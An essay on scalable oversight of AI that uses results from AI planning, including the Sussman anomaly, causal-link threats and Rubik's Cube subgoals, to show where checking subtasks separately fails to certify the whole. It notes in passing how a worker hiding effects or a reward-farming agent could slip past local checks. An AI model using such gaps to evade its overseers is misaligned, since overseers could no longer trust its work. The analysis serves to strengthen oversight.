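# When subtasks interact: a limit on overseeing AI by dividing its work into parts

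## Dividing a task and checking the parts

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems reliable feedback on work that people cannot judge directly. One approach is to divide the work into small subtasks, check each one separately, and trust the whole if every part passes. But subtasks interact. One worker's correct result can undo another worker's result or change its value, and checking each subtask separately can miss this. Researchers in AI planning, who develop methods for finding sequences of actions that achieve a goal, have studied such interactions since the 1970s. They can specify fairly precisely which sets of subgoals a planner may pursue one at a time, and much of what they learned also applies to overseeing AI.

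### Feedback on work too hard to judge

The problem was first called "scalable supervision". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and had in mind objectives too expensive to evaluate often. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were more concerned with supervisors' ability than with cost. They define scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, whether as labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance. In their example, a language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with plenty of outdated and mistaken material. They ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only appropriate medical advice without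 asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature.

An obvious approach is to divide the question. Nobody in that group can judge a treatment plan, but they may be able to check whether a trial included patients over seventy, or whether a conversion from grams to milligrams is right. A textbook chapter, *Task Decomposition*, makes the general argument that simpler tasks are easier to verify, so it is easier to produce a training signal for them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that splits a complex request into a tree of local choices and asks the user only to select or rank options. According to the paper, non-experts can then supervise the work without understanding its full scope.

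*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which people check the easier subtasks and their judgements propagate up to the main task. Iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person with many assistants, relies on this pattern. So does debate, in which two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a point that a judge can settle.

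### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored Cognition*, by the research non-profit Ought, presents an especially ambitious version of the idea. It starts from a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question from an unfamiliar field of physics, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the answer can draw on about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody has thought for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought asks how far "small and mostly context-free contributions" of this sort can go.

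In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) more formally hypothesize that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly breaking them down into self-contained, interpretable subtasks that are easier than the original. A subtask is "self-contained" if someone can solve it without knowing the broader context. If the task is a hard physics problem, for example, someone could solve a self-contained subtask without having seen the problem or even knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary division of labour is less demanding, since the people who design an electric car's battery and steering generally know that they are building a car.

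The strictness matters because if a worker needs to see the whole problem to do one part, a checker probably does too, and dividing the task then saves the checker very little work. Strictness also helps make reasoning visible. Ought contrasts systems trained on their final results with systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly, and treats factored cognition as a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

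However, self-containment limits only what a worker must know before starting a subtask. A worker can solve a subtask in isolation and still produce a result that ruins another worker's.

### When good parts make a good whole

A local check uses only one subtask's instructions and output, while a global check compares the assembled result with the original request. Schemes that divide the work rely on the inference that if every part passes its local check, the whole is good. This inference is necessary because a person who could easily run the global check would have little reason to divide the work. Bowkis and colleagues observe that existing oversight protocols are based on the assumption that recombining the parts is straightforward.

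There is a condition under which it is. Suppose n workers produce outputs x₁, …, xₙ, and V is the value of the assembled result. V is a separable objective if there are scores v₁, …, vₙ, each depending on one output alone, such that

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(v₁(x₁), …, vₙ(xₙ)),

where f never falls when one of the scores rises. It follows at once that the best parts make the best whole: replace the parts one at a time with higher-scoring ones, and the value of the whole never drops. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for teams of learning agents and build a training method on it. Each agent picks the action with its own highest score, and the team gets its best joint action without searching through every combination. A second consequence matters more for oversight. If every part scores at least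 some pass mark tᵢ, the whole is worth at least f(t₁, …, tₙ), so local checks can certify a minimum quality for the whole.

Two small examples from the same paper show the condition holding and failing. Two workers each choose between version A and version B of their part.

| First worker | Second worker | Value, separable case | Value, interacting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 2 |
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
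| B | A | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 8 | 8 |

In the separable case, A counts as 0 and B as 1. Two Bs are worth far more than twice a single B, so the values do not simply add up. This causes no problem, because B is better than A whatever the other worker does. Two workers who each choose the better version will both choose B and get 8.

The interacting case differs in one entry. If the other worker chooses A, the whole is worth 2 when this worker chooses A and 1 when this worker chooses B. If the other worker chooses B, those values are 1 and 8. No score for one worker's output alone can rank A and B correctly in both cases. Suppose a checker tests each part with the other part held at A. Both workers choose A, both pass, and the whole is worth 2 instead of 8. If only one worker switched to B, the value would fall to 1. A checker who assumed that the other worker was equally likely to choose A or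 B would prefer B, which averages 4.5 against 1.5 for A. So whether local checks give the right answer on an interacting task depends on a guess about the rest of the work.

Even when a task is separable, the pass mark for each part can be too low. If 100 independent steps are each right 99% of the time, and the whole needs all of them, the whole is right about 37% of the time, even though no step interferes with another.

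Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a less obvious case. One agent has capability u, another has capability w, and a forbidden outcome requires both. Each agent passes a check that it cannot reach the outcome alone, but together they can reach it. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods, and acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known in logic and computer security, but anyone can verify the example by hand. The example is technically separable, since removing a capability from either agent never makes the pair less safe. A local check could guarantee the pair's safety by forbidding u to every agent, but it would also fail agents that are harmless on their own.

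Testing the parts in pairs would catch the failure in Spera's example, but not every failure. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines updates to the harness, the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. The researchers ran all eight combinations of each set of three updates, from none installed to all three, and found some sets in which only the full combination was unsafe. With ten updates, there would be 1,024 combinations to test.

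### Some vocabulary from planning

Planners describe the world as a state, the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to or removes from the state. A plan is a sequence of actions. It works if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The goal is usually a conjunction of several subgoals, which must all be true at the same time.

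A room has a bare white wall and a dirty floor. The goal is for the wall to be blue, a shelf to be on the wall, and the floor to be clean.

| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | The wall is clear | The wall is blue; the floor is dirty |
| Hang the shelf | None | The shelf is on the wall; the wall is no longer clear |
| Sweep | None | The floor is clean |

From the starting state, each action achieves its own subgoal. But if a worker sweeps the floor, then paints the wall, then hangs the shelf, the room ends with paint on the floor. An inspector who came in after each job and looked only at that job would pass all three, having seen a clean floor, a blue wall and a hung shelf. Planners call this problem clobbering, which means that an action taken for one subgoal destroys a condition that another subgoal has achieved or needs. Hanging the shelf first is also clobbering,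 because the painter needs a clear wall. Only two of the six possible orders work, the ones that begin with painting.

A score for the sweeper's work alone can't replace the goal, because the goal concerns the floor at the end, which also depends on the painter. This is true even though the objective is a conjunction, which looks easy to separate because making one more subgoal true never hurts. A better order solves the problem in this room, but no order solves it for the individual pieces of a Rubik's Cube.

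### Three separate questions

People who say that a task "decomposes" may mean that a suitable division exists, that someone can find it, or that checking the parts is enough to verify the whole. The planning problems and oversight schemes below differ in which of these are true.

*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 AI safety course, collects some familiar arguments about whether a task can be divided at all, but they don't settle much. One argument in favour is that humanity reached the Moon, though no single person could. But the engineers of the Moon programme knew where the rocket was going, so their success is weak evidence about work done without context. One argument against is that some tasks are serial. Such tasks can't be done in parallel, but a chain of workers can still divide them. Another is that Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs at chess in 1999, even though strong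 players coordinated them. The team chose its moves by vote, however, which is hardly factored cognition. Any job that a computer program can do already breaks into steps that a clerk could follow, so a large class of tasks can be divided.

Finding the division is harder. In a passage quoted in *AGISF Week 4*, OpenAI assumed that a person given a piece of a task can "identify clear smaller components of which it's made up". *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this, with a model doing the dividing. GPT-5-mini split 191 questions on which it had low confidence into about nine subtasks each. People recruited online answered the subtasks it was least sure of, and the model assembled a final answer. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 18 on a set of very hard expert questions and 25 on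 reading comprehension. It did not change on three tests of detecting deception, and it fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions.

The researchers attribute the deception result to how the task was split. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening advice, and none involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Even perfect answers to every subtask could have left that question unanswered. The numbers deserve some caution because the questions came from eight datasets and the raters were not experts. The model also sent people only 0.5% of the reading-comprehension subtasks, so their answers probably contributed little to the largest gain. But omitting the question about suspicious behavior is a problem regardless of the statistics. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), from October,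 still treats as open which tasks can be usefully divided and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are.

Certification can fail even when the first two questions have satisfactory answers, as it did with the inspector and the floor. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of language-model agents, reports that agents that get most individual steps right often fail the whole task. However, the steps they get wrong may be enough to explain those failures.

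*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. For each of 354 mathematics problems, a strong model wrote a fixed list of intermediate results, called milestones. Six other models then tried each milestone alone and the full problem, with eight attempts at each. On 33 to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone at least once but never solved the full problem, even when given the list and all the correct intermediate answers. Removing suspected grading errors lowers the range to 24 to 37%. These percentages do not apply to mathematics in general, because the researchers selected problems that one small model could solve in parts but not whole. The six models also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

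The milestone test also leaves out the last step, which joins the intermediate results, because testing it would give away the answer. On one problem, the model Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when it was given both answers, it still failed the full problem all eight times. With the same milestones and answers, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts. Qwen3-8B's perfect score on the parts therefore did not show that a division adequate for another model would be useless to it.

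## Three blocks: one subgoal undoes another

In the room with the bare wall, a worker could avoid clobbering by painting first. The Sussman anomaly, the best-known example of clobbering in AI planning, has only two subgoals, but neither order avoids the problem if the planner completes one by the shortest route before starting the other. The planner then has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second.

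Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C is on top of A, and B stands by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, to the table or onto another block that has nothing on top of it.

### Neither subgoal can simply go first

Suppose the planner starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. C is in the way, so the shortest plan is to move C to the table and then A onto B. B must then go onto C, but A is on top of it, so the hand has to take A off, move B onto C and put A back on B. This takes five moves in total, and the third undoes the subgoal that the first two achieved.

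Putting B on C first takes only one move, because both blocks are clear, but it leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, gives the resulting plan, also five moves long: B onto C, B back to the table, C to the table, B onto C again, and A onto B. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, says that this order leads to a longer plan than the other order. The two accounts probably differ because STRIPS, the planner Tate was describing, would finish putting A on B before going back to repair B on C. It would then have to take A off again, for a total of seven moves.

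Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last form the shortest plan for putting A on B, and the middle one is the shortest plan for putting B on C. Dyer describes this in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* as interleaving the steps for the two subgoals. Two workers planning separately would have found all three moves between them. But only one of the six possible orders works, and it requires the first worker to pause after moving C so that the second can move B.

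The subgoal of putting B on C can be finished first and never undone if C is moved to the table beforehand. But a worker whose only job is to put B on C has no reason to move C, since C is already clear.

The five-move plans do reach the goal, and as Nau remarks, the anomaly wouldn't matter to someone who didn't care how good the plan was. A planner can recover from a bad move with blocks because the hand can reverse it, but some domains don't allow this. Pérez and Veloso, in *Goal Interactions and Plan Quality*, mention a planning problem in which a rocket must deliver two objects but can fly only once. If it leaves with only one object aboard, no later step can deliver the other.

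### HACKER and the linear assumption

The anomaly is named after Gerald Sussman of MIT. His *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a program that solves problems by writing small procedures and debugging them. HACKER relied on what Sussman called the linear assumption, that subgoals are independent and a planner can achieve them one after another in any order. Sussman knew that this is often false. HACKER wrote a plan as if it were true, simulated the plan, and tried to fix whatever went wrong.

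It is sensible to start by assuming that subgoals are independent. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, points out that ten subgoals have over three million possible orders, far too many to search through for one in which no subgoal interferes with another. Tate (1975), in a doctoral thesis, also says that assuming independence can drastically reduce the search. Oversight schemes that check parts separately make much the same assumption for similar reasons, but those that rely on local checks alone lack HACKER's second stage, which looked for interactions.

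Sussman's early *Progress Report* (1973) shows how the debugging worked. Sussman asks for A on B while C is still on A. The basic move fails with an error, so HACKER adds code that clears the top of a block before moving it. The new code also "protects" each condition after achieving it, so that the program can detect a later step that undoes it.

Cohen traces how HACKER handles the anomaly. HACKER has learned from earlier problems to build from the ground up, so it first puts B on C. To clear A, it would then have to take B off C, which violates the protection. It swaps the two subgoals, but then clearing B means taking A off, which is another violation. With no orders left to try, it permits the violation and accepts a longer plan. HACKER detects the interaction both times but cannot repair it, because it can reorder only the two main subgoals, and the step that has to come first, clearing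 A, is part of one of them.

Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, can move such a part. After both orders fail, it takes the condition that caused the last violation, "A is clear", and puts it ahead of both main subgoals. In Tate's trace, the program simulates eight actions to find the three-move plan and takes about two seconds of computer time. Another planner of the period, by Richard Waldinger, inserts steps one by one. As Cohen describes it, the planner first plans for A on B, then tries to add "B onto C" at the end. A blocks that move, so the planner shifts the new step back until it fits.

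### Causal links and threats

All of these programs choose an order and then revise it. A partial-order planner instead leaves steps unordered until there is a reason to order them. According to Minton, Bresina and Drummond's *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Earl Sacerdoti introduced this approach in 1975 to avoid committing too early to an order for the subgoals.

Many such planners use causal links, which record that one step makes a condition true for a later step. The planner must keep that condition true between the two steps. It takes a precondition that has no link yet, finds or adds a step that makes it true, and records the link. It then checks whether any step threatens a link, meaning that the step deletes the condition and could run between the two linked steps. If so, the planner orders the threatening step before the first linked step or after the second. If neither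 order is possible, it backtracks and tries another way to achieve the condition.

To apply this to the blocks, we treat the initial situation as a step called Start, which supplies all the initial facts, and the goal as a step called Finish, which requires A on B and B on C. The three moves then give ten links.

| Condition | Supplier | User | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is on A | Start | C to table | None |
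| C is clear | Start | C to table | B onto C |
| B is clear | Start | B onto C | A onto B |
| C is clear | Start | B onto C | None |
| B is on the table | Start | B onto C | None |
| A is clear | C to table | A onto B | None |
| B is clear | Start | A onto B | None |
| A is on the table | Start | A onto B | None |
| A is on B | A onto B | Finish | None |
| B is on C | B onto C | Finish | None |

The hand can move C to the table only while C is clear, and moving B onto C covers it. Nothing can come before Start, so B must move after C does. The hand also needs B to be clear when it moves B, and moving A onto B covers it, so A must move after B. These two constraints give the three-move plan, and the planner never has to decide which subgoal to finish first.

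Comparing each of the three moves with each of the ten links takes 30 comparisons. The planner can skip 11 of them because the move is the link's supplier or user. In two of the remaining 19, the move threatens the link. In general, a plan of n steps with at most p preconditions each has about np links, plus a few for the goal, so it needs roughly n²p comparisons. Ten steps with three preconditions each need about 300 comparisons, while there are 3.6 million possible orders for the steps.

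Once every precondition has a link and no step threatens any link, the plan works in every order that the constraints allow. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt give a simple planner based on a later program of Tate's. They describe it as sound, meaning that any plan it returns will work, and complete, meaning that it can find a plan whenever one exists.

Finding a plan can still take a long time, because many threats have two possible fixes and the choices multiply. Minton and colleagues compared a partial-order planner with a closely matched planner that always put every step in order. The partial-order planner never had more plans to search through, and sometimes had exponentially fewer. But in one domain its speed advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced depth-first search with repeated sampling.

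Sometimes neither fix is available. Tate mentions the problem of swapping the values of two computer registers. Suppose the first holds 3 and the second holds 7. Copying the first into the second erases the 7, and copying the second into the first erases the 3, so each copy would have to come after the other. No order works, and the planner has to add a step, such as saving one of the values in a third register.

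### What a checker needs to see

A critic can demonstrate this kind of clobbering by citing one step and one link, which helps oversight. Suppose someone proposes the plan "B onto C, C to the table, A onto B". To show that it fails, the critic only has to point out that the second move needs C to be clear and that the first move covers it. The judge does not need to know what the tower is for or how the rest of the plan goes.

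A checker confined to one subtask can't find this witness. If a second customer has the same blocks in the same positions but wants only B on C, moving B straight onto C is the ideal solution. In the anomaly, the same move in response to the same instruction is a mistake. A local check can't tell the two cases apart, so it will be wrong in one of them. A more intelligent or careful checker would have the same problem, because the relevant information is in another subtask.

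However, the checker doesn't need to see everything. Each worker could submit, along with the result, a list of the conditions the work relied on and a list of what it changed. The checker could then compare the lists without redoing any of the work. With 100 subtasks that each rely on three conditions, this takes about 30,000 comparisons, which would be tedious for a person but is trivial for a computer.

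Two features of the blocks world make this easier than usual. The first is that each action always deletes the same facts, so comparing one step with one link is enough. If moving B could knock C over only when the table was wet, a threat might also depend on whoever spilled the water. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* reports real cases of this kind, in which software updates were unsafe only when three were combined.

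More importantly, the planner starts with a complete list of what every action does. A painter who doesn't realize that paint drips won't list "the floor is dirty" among the effects of painting, so comparing the lists won't reveal the conflict. Nobody has a complete list of effects for software or a chain of medical reasoning, and a worker with something to hide could leave out the important one. So this easy comparison depends on lists that the overseer must check in some other way.

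### Korf's objection

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, thought the blocks world was a poor test of methods for handling interactions. He argued that the interaction comes from the subgoals researchers chose, not from the blocks themselves. With "C on the table" added as the first subgoal, the hand can move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, without undoing any subgoal. Even the General Problem Solver, an older program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that achieves subgoals in a fixed order, could solve the problem this way. This also works for taller stacks if the planner puts the bottom block on the table first and works upwards.

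Korf is right about this. The original goal already implied the extra subgoal. There are only three blocks, so if A is on B and B is on C, C must be on the table. HACKER started in the right order, from the bottom up, but its list of subgoals began one level too high.

However, the objection moves the burden to whoever divides the task. Before any worker starts, that person has to notice a condition that nobody asked for and see that it must be met first. This was easy for Korf, who could see the whole problem and knew how stacks of blocks behave. It is much harder for someone overseeing work they can't judge. They could ask an AI to divide the task, but then somebody has to check the division, and a missing subtask is harder to spot than a bad answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, for example, GPT-5-mini left out the check for suspicious behavior.

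With causal links, the overseer doesn't have to guess the right subgoals in advance. The overseer can begin with the naive division, A on B and B on C, and the comparison will show that C has to move before B does. This approach has limits, though. Korf observed that most of the early blocks-world programs only rearranged the actions for the separate subgoals and could not add new ones to deal with an interaction. Such methods, Korf noted, suit problems whose subgoals are nearly independent. Korf doubted that they would make progress on Rubik's Cube, where every published solution disturbs pieces already in place.

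### Interactions that break nothing

In every interaction so far, one step destroys something another step needs. Nau argued that planners had paid too little attention to the opposite case, the enabling-condition interaction, in which an action for one goal makes another goal easier to achieve.

In one of Nau's examples, adapted from Robert Wilensky, John wants bread and milk. He lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, and the shops are one mile apart. If one planner handles the bread and another the milk, each will send John on a four-mile round trip, and he will travel eight miles. A single trip to both shops is five miles. Neither planner made a mistake, since four miles is the shortest trip for either errand alone. A checker who scored the errands separately would mark the combined trip down, because it is a mile longer than either errand requires.

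The same thing happens with blocks. Suppose A is on C, B and D stand alone, and the goals are to have A on B and C on D. A planner that starts with C on D will move A to the table, then C onto D, then A onto B. No subgoal is undone, but the plan is one move too long, because moving A straight onto B would also have uncovered C. So even a division that never requires undoing one subgoal to achieve another, such as Korf's, can produce a wasteful plan.

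These savings can be very hard to find. Nau considers simple planning problems in which no action ever deletes a fact or requires a fact to be false. Clobbering is then impossible, and a planner can quickly find a plan by working on each subgoal separately. But deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Nau and Naresh Gupta had shown that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is also hard in this sense. The difficulty came from groups of blocks that stand in each other's way, not from interactions like the Sussman anomaly. The planner must choose which block to set aside, and the best choice depends on which other blocks that would free.

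Pérez and Veloso describe what they call quality goal interactions, which do not appear in the preconditions and effects of the actions. Their example is a metal part that needs two reamed holes. For each hole, a machine drills a small starting spot, then drills the hole, then smooths it with a reamer, and each operation needs a different tool. Finishing one hole before starting the other takes 15 steps, not counting those that hold the part in place, and six tool set-ups. Drilling both spots, then drilling both holes, and then reaming both takes 12 steps and three tool set-ups. Both plans are valid, and the problem description does not indicate that the second is better.

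A pass-or-fail check on each hole will pass both plans, because both holes are fine. A comparison of steps with causal links will also pass them, since no step deletes a condition that another still needs. Even a global check will miss the problem if it only tests whether the part has two reamed holes. To notice the waste, a checker has to measure the cost of the whole plan and know roughly what a better one would cost.

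Once someone finds a better plan, it is easy to demonstrate, because anyone can see that 12 steps are fewer than 15. It is much harder to show that no better plan exists. Pérez and Veloso's prototype relied on a human expert to say that a plan wasn't good enough and to supply improvements. The system turned these improvements into rules, such as making the second starting spot while the spot drill is still in the machine. That works well in a machine shop, where the experts can judge the whole plan.

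## Rubik's Cube: subgoals that must be undone

Adding one subgoal, "C on the table", makes the three-block problem easy. The obvious subgoals for Rubik's Cube, getting each piece into its place, are harder to make work.

### Serializable subgoals

Korf calls a set of subgoals serializable if they can be achieved in some order without undoing any already achieved. The General Problem Solver works only when such an order exists.

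The 2×2×2 version of the cube shows why its pieces have no such order. It has eight pieces, one at each corner, and a twist turns the four pieces on one side by a quarter or half turn. Suppose a solver has finished the four bottom pieces. The top pieces could be in any of 648 arrangements, but the only twist that leaves the bottom pieces alone turns the whole top layer, and it can reach just four of those arrangements. Unless the solved arrangement is one of the four, which is unlikely, the solver has to move some of the bottom pieces out of place. Starting with different pieces only changes when the solver gets stuck.

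### Counting finished pieces

The number of finished pieces might still be a rough guide to progress, even if it sometimes has to fall. Korf tested this on the 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to visit them all. A program worked outwards from the solved cube and recorded how many moves each state was from it. The average was 8.76 and the maximum 11. Korf then compared these distances with four measures of progress.

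| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Finished pieces | Count the pieces that are in the right place and the right way round |
| Partial credit | Give each piece one point for the right place and one for the right orientation |
| Matching neighbours | Count the adjacent pairs that are correct relative to each other |
| Separate distances | Find the fewest moves that would put each piece right if the others didn't matter, and add these up |

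None of them was useful. When Korf grouped the states by score, almost every group's average distance from the solution was within 10% of the overall average of 8.76 moves. No group averaged even one move closer than that, and the states that scored nearest to the solved cube were slightly further from it than average.

The failure of the fourth measure matters most for oversight. The measure uses the exact distance for each piece, but one twist moves four pieces, and a twist that helps one of them may hurt the other three. The sum of the distances therefore doesn't predict the distance for the whole cube.

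Suppose a developer trains an agent to solve the cube by giving it a point when a piece moves into place and deducting one when a piece moves out of place. Every complete solution from the same starting state then earns the same total, so the reward neither misleads nor helps an agent that plans all the way to the end. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead will be reluctant to move pieces out of place, and may never solve the cube. If the developer forgets to deduct points, the agent can keep earning them forever by repeatedly moving one piece out and back.

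Korf suspected that any useful estimate of distance would have to be complicated. He later built such estimates from very large precomputed tables, and other researchers have trained neural networks to produce them. Neither is much like a tally an overseer could make by looking at the cube.

### One move closer

Korf mentions two trivial exceptions to the claim that the cube's subgoals are not serializable. A solver can treat the whole goal as a single subgoal, which leaves nothing to undo. Or each subgoal can be to reach a state one move closer to the solution, and a solver can achieve these in sequence on any solvable puzzle without going back.

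It is hard to check whether a move brings the cube closer to being solved. Korf knew of no way to do this except brute-force search or a table of every state. For the full 3×3×3 cube, which has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states, he estimated that a brute-force search at a million twists per second would take 700,000 years on average.

A quick way to check whether a twist brings the cube closer to its solution would also give a quick way to solve it. The 2×2×2 cube has nine different twists, counting a turn of one side as the same as the opposite turn of the other side. Someone with a reliable checker could try each twist, keep one that passed the check, and repeat. Since no state is more than 11 moves from the solution, this would take at most 99 checks. An overseer who wants to reward an AI for each step that makes real progress needs the same kind of checker, which may be as hard to build as a system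 that does the task.

This is a problem only for checking individual steps. Anyone can check a complete solution by making the moves and looking at the cube. The steps are therefore harder to check than the whole solution, whereas people usually divide up work in the hope that the parts will be easier to check.

Some useful subgoals lie between these extremes. In 1981 the mathematician Morwen Thistlethwaite devised a four-stage method for the full cube. The first stage reaches a state that the solver can finish without any more quarter turns of the top and bottom. The second and third stages do the same for the other two pairs of opposite faces, and the last uses only half turns. Each stage uses only the turns that are still allowed, so it never undoes an earlier one. A computer can check these subgoals with little computation, but a person looking at the cube after the first stage would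 see a jumble. Korf's complaint about the blocks world, that the interaction came from the choice of subgoals, therefore applies to the cube as well, though finding better subgoals took some group theory.

### Macro-operators as larger units

Korf kept the obvious subgoals but used larger steps. A macro-operator, or macro, is a fixed sequence of moves that the solver treats as one step. Each of Korf's macros puts one more piece in place. It may disturb finished pieces along the way, but it restores them all by the end. Ranan Banerji had independently suggested using macros like this.

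A checker who looked at the cube after every twist would keep seeing finished pieces move out of place. One who looked only after each macro would see the number of finished pieces rise every time, and could simply check that the earlier pieces were still right and that the next one was too. This suggests that if checks on small steps keep raising false alarms, an overseer can look for longer stretches of work that end with all the finished parts correct.

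Korf's program stores its macros in a table, with a column for each piece and a row for each place and orientation a piece might have. To solve a cube, it looks up the macro for the first piece's current place and orientation, applies it, and then does the same for each remaining piece in turn, without any search.

The table is small because its size comes from adding the possibilities for each piece, while the number of states comes from multiplying them. On the 2×2×2 cube, one piece can serve as the fixed reference point. The next piece can be in any of seven places and three orientations, which makes 21 possibilities. The piece after that has six places left, and so 18 possibilities, and the following ones have 15, 12, 9 and 6. The position of the last piece is then forced. Multiplying these numbers gives the 3,674,160 states. Adding them gives 81 table entries, of which six are for pieces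 that are already right and need no macro. That leaves 75 macros, and the full cube needs only 238.

The solutions are longer, though, averaging 27 moves on the 2×2×2 cube, about three times the shortest possible. On the full cube they average about 86 moves, still fewer than the 125 that Korf found in an informal survey of ten people. The units can also be large, since some macros for the 2×2×2 cube take 11 moves, as many as the hardest state needs for a complete solution.

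### When one test of a macro is enough

Applying a macro to a solved cube once is enough to find out which pieces it returns to their places. The macro will preserve those pieces in every other state too, wherever the remaining pieces are. Korf's learning program relies on this, and it filled the table for the full cube in under 15 minutes on an early-1980s computer.

The test works because of a property that Korf calls operator decomposability. Describe a state as a list (s₁, …, sₙ), where sᵢ is the place and orientation of piece i. A move f is totally decomposable if

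f(s₁, …, sₙ) = (f₁(s₁), …, fₙ(sₙ)),

which means that where a piece goes depends only on where it was. Every twist of the cube has this property. The pieces interact only because a solver can't turn one without turning others.

A weaker condition, serial decomposability, is enough for a macro table to exist. It holds when the pieces can be ordered so that each move's effect on a piece depends only on that piece and earlier ones. The Eight Puzzle, which has eight numbered sliding tiles and one empty square in a 3×3 frame, meets this condition. Whether a tile can move depends on where the empty square is, so the solver has to position the empty square first. But if we describe the same puzzle by listing which tile is in each square, no order works. The condition therefore depends on the description of the problem as well as on the problem itself.

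Overseers can't rely on this property elsewhere. In software, the effect of a change to one module may depend on code that another programmer adds next week, so a test that passes today is weak evidence of what the same change would do in a different version of the program.

### Classes of interaction

Korf's definition requires only that some order works, but how many orders work matters a lot. In 1994 Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld divided serializable subgoals into trivially and laboriously serializable ones. Together with independent and nonserializable subgoals, these make four classes.

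| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A planner can merge separate plans for the subgoals without changing them | Two robots build towers in different rooms |
| Trivially serializable | Every order works, and the planner never has to undo a subgoal | One van delivers two parcels |
| Laboriously serializable | Some order works, but so many fail that a planner is likely to choose a bad one | One brush paints objects in many colours |
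| Nonserializable | No order works | The pieces of Rubik's Cube |

The van's two deliveries are not independent, because each delivery's separate plan starts with the van at the depot. But after making either delivery, the van can drive on to the other.

The painting example comes from *FLECS*, a paper about a planner of that name. The brush never washes completely clean, so the painter has to go from the lightest colour to the darkest. The paper tests problems with up to fifteen goals. Fifteen goals can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, and only one works. A planner that paints as soon as it picks a goal has to keep backtracking. Someone who knows about paint sorts the colours first, so a laboriously serializable problem may be easy for someone who understands why the order matters.

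Terminology varies. *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) calls subgoals independent if a planner can complete them in any order, which would include the van's deliveries. It also adds a class, block-serializable, for problems in which some subgoals have to be completed together as a block, but the blocks can be completed one after another. In its example, a pan has to be both hot and on the stove. If all the subgoals belong to one block, the problem is nonserializable. Blocks are similar to macros for the cube, since in both cases the checker should wait until the end of a larger unit. The method trains a neural network to predict a graph of the dependencies between subgoals, so the network has to learn which subgoals form blocks.

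### The class depends on the plans

The three-block problem fits more than one of these classes. *An Analysis of Conjunctive Goal Planning* (1986), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, gives a condition that helps explain why, for problems with finitely many states and reversible moves. The states in which a subgoal holds may fall into separate groups, where two states belong to the same group if a planner can move between them without undoing the subgoal. A planner that has achieved the subgoal can keep it and still reach the goal only if its current state is in a group that contains a goal state.

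B is on C in three states of the three-block problem. In the first, A is on the table. In the second, A is on B, which is the goal. These two states are one move apart, so they form a group. In the third, C is still on A, and the only possible moves take B off C. Moving B straight onto C leads to this third state, where a planner that can't undo the subgoal is stuck. Putting A on B first is worse, because the goal state is then in a group by itself. Its only moves take A off B, so a planner can't reach it from any other state where A is on B without undoing that subgoal.

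The solution is still to move C to the table first, which is not the shortest way to put B on C. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) describes a similar issue in a planner that works backwards from the goal. The planner achieves subgoals in order without undoing earlier ones, but it is guaranteed to find a solution only if it is allowed to go back and try other ways of achieving each subgoal, which takes more time.

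Subbarao Kambhampati, Laurie Ihrig and Biplav Srivastava argued in 1996 that the class of a problem depends on the kind of plan that a planner keeps. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a slide that summarizes this work, therefore defines trivial serializability relative to a class of plans. Two subgoals are trivially serializable if a planner can extend every plan in that class for one subgoal into a plan for both.

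Suppose a planner keeps only shortest plans, adds new steps only at the end, and protects finished subgoals. Its plan for A on B is "C to the table, A onto B", and its plan for B on C is "B onto C". It can't extend either one into a plan for both, so the subgoals are nonserializable for this planner. If it could insert steps anywhere, as a partial-order planner does, it could extend both of these plans. It could put "B onto C" in the middle of the first plan, or put "C to the table" before the second and "A onto B" after it. The same subgoals for the same blocks would then be trivially serializable.

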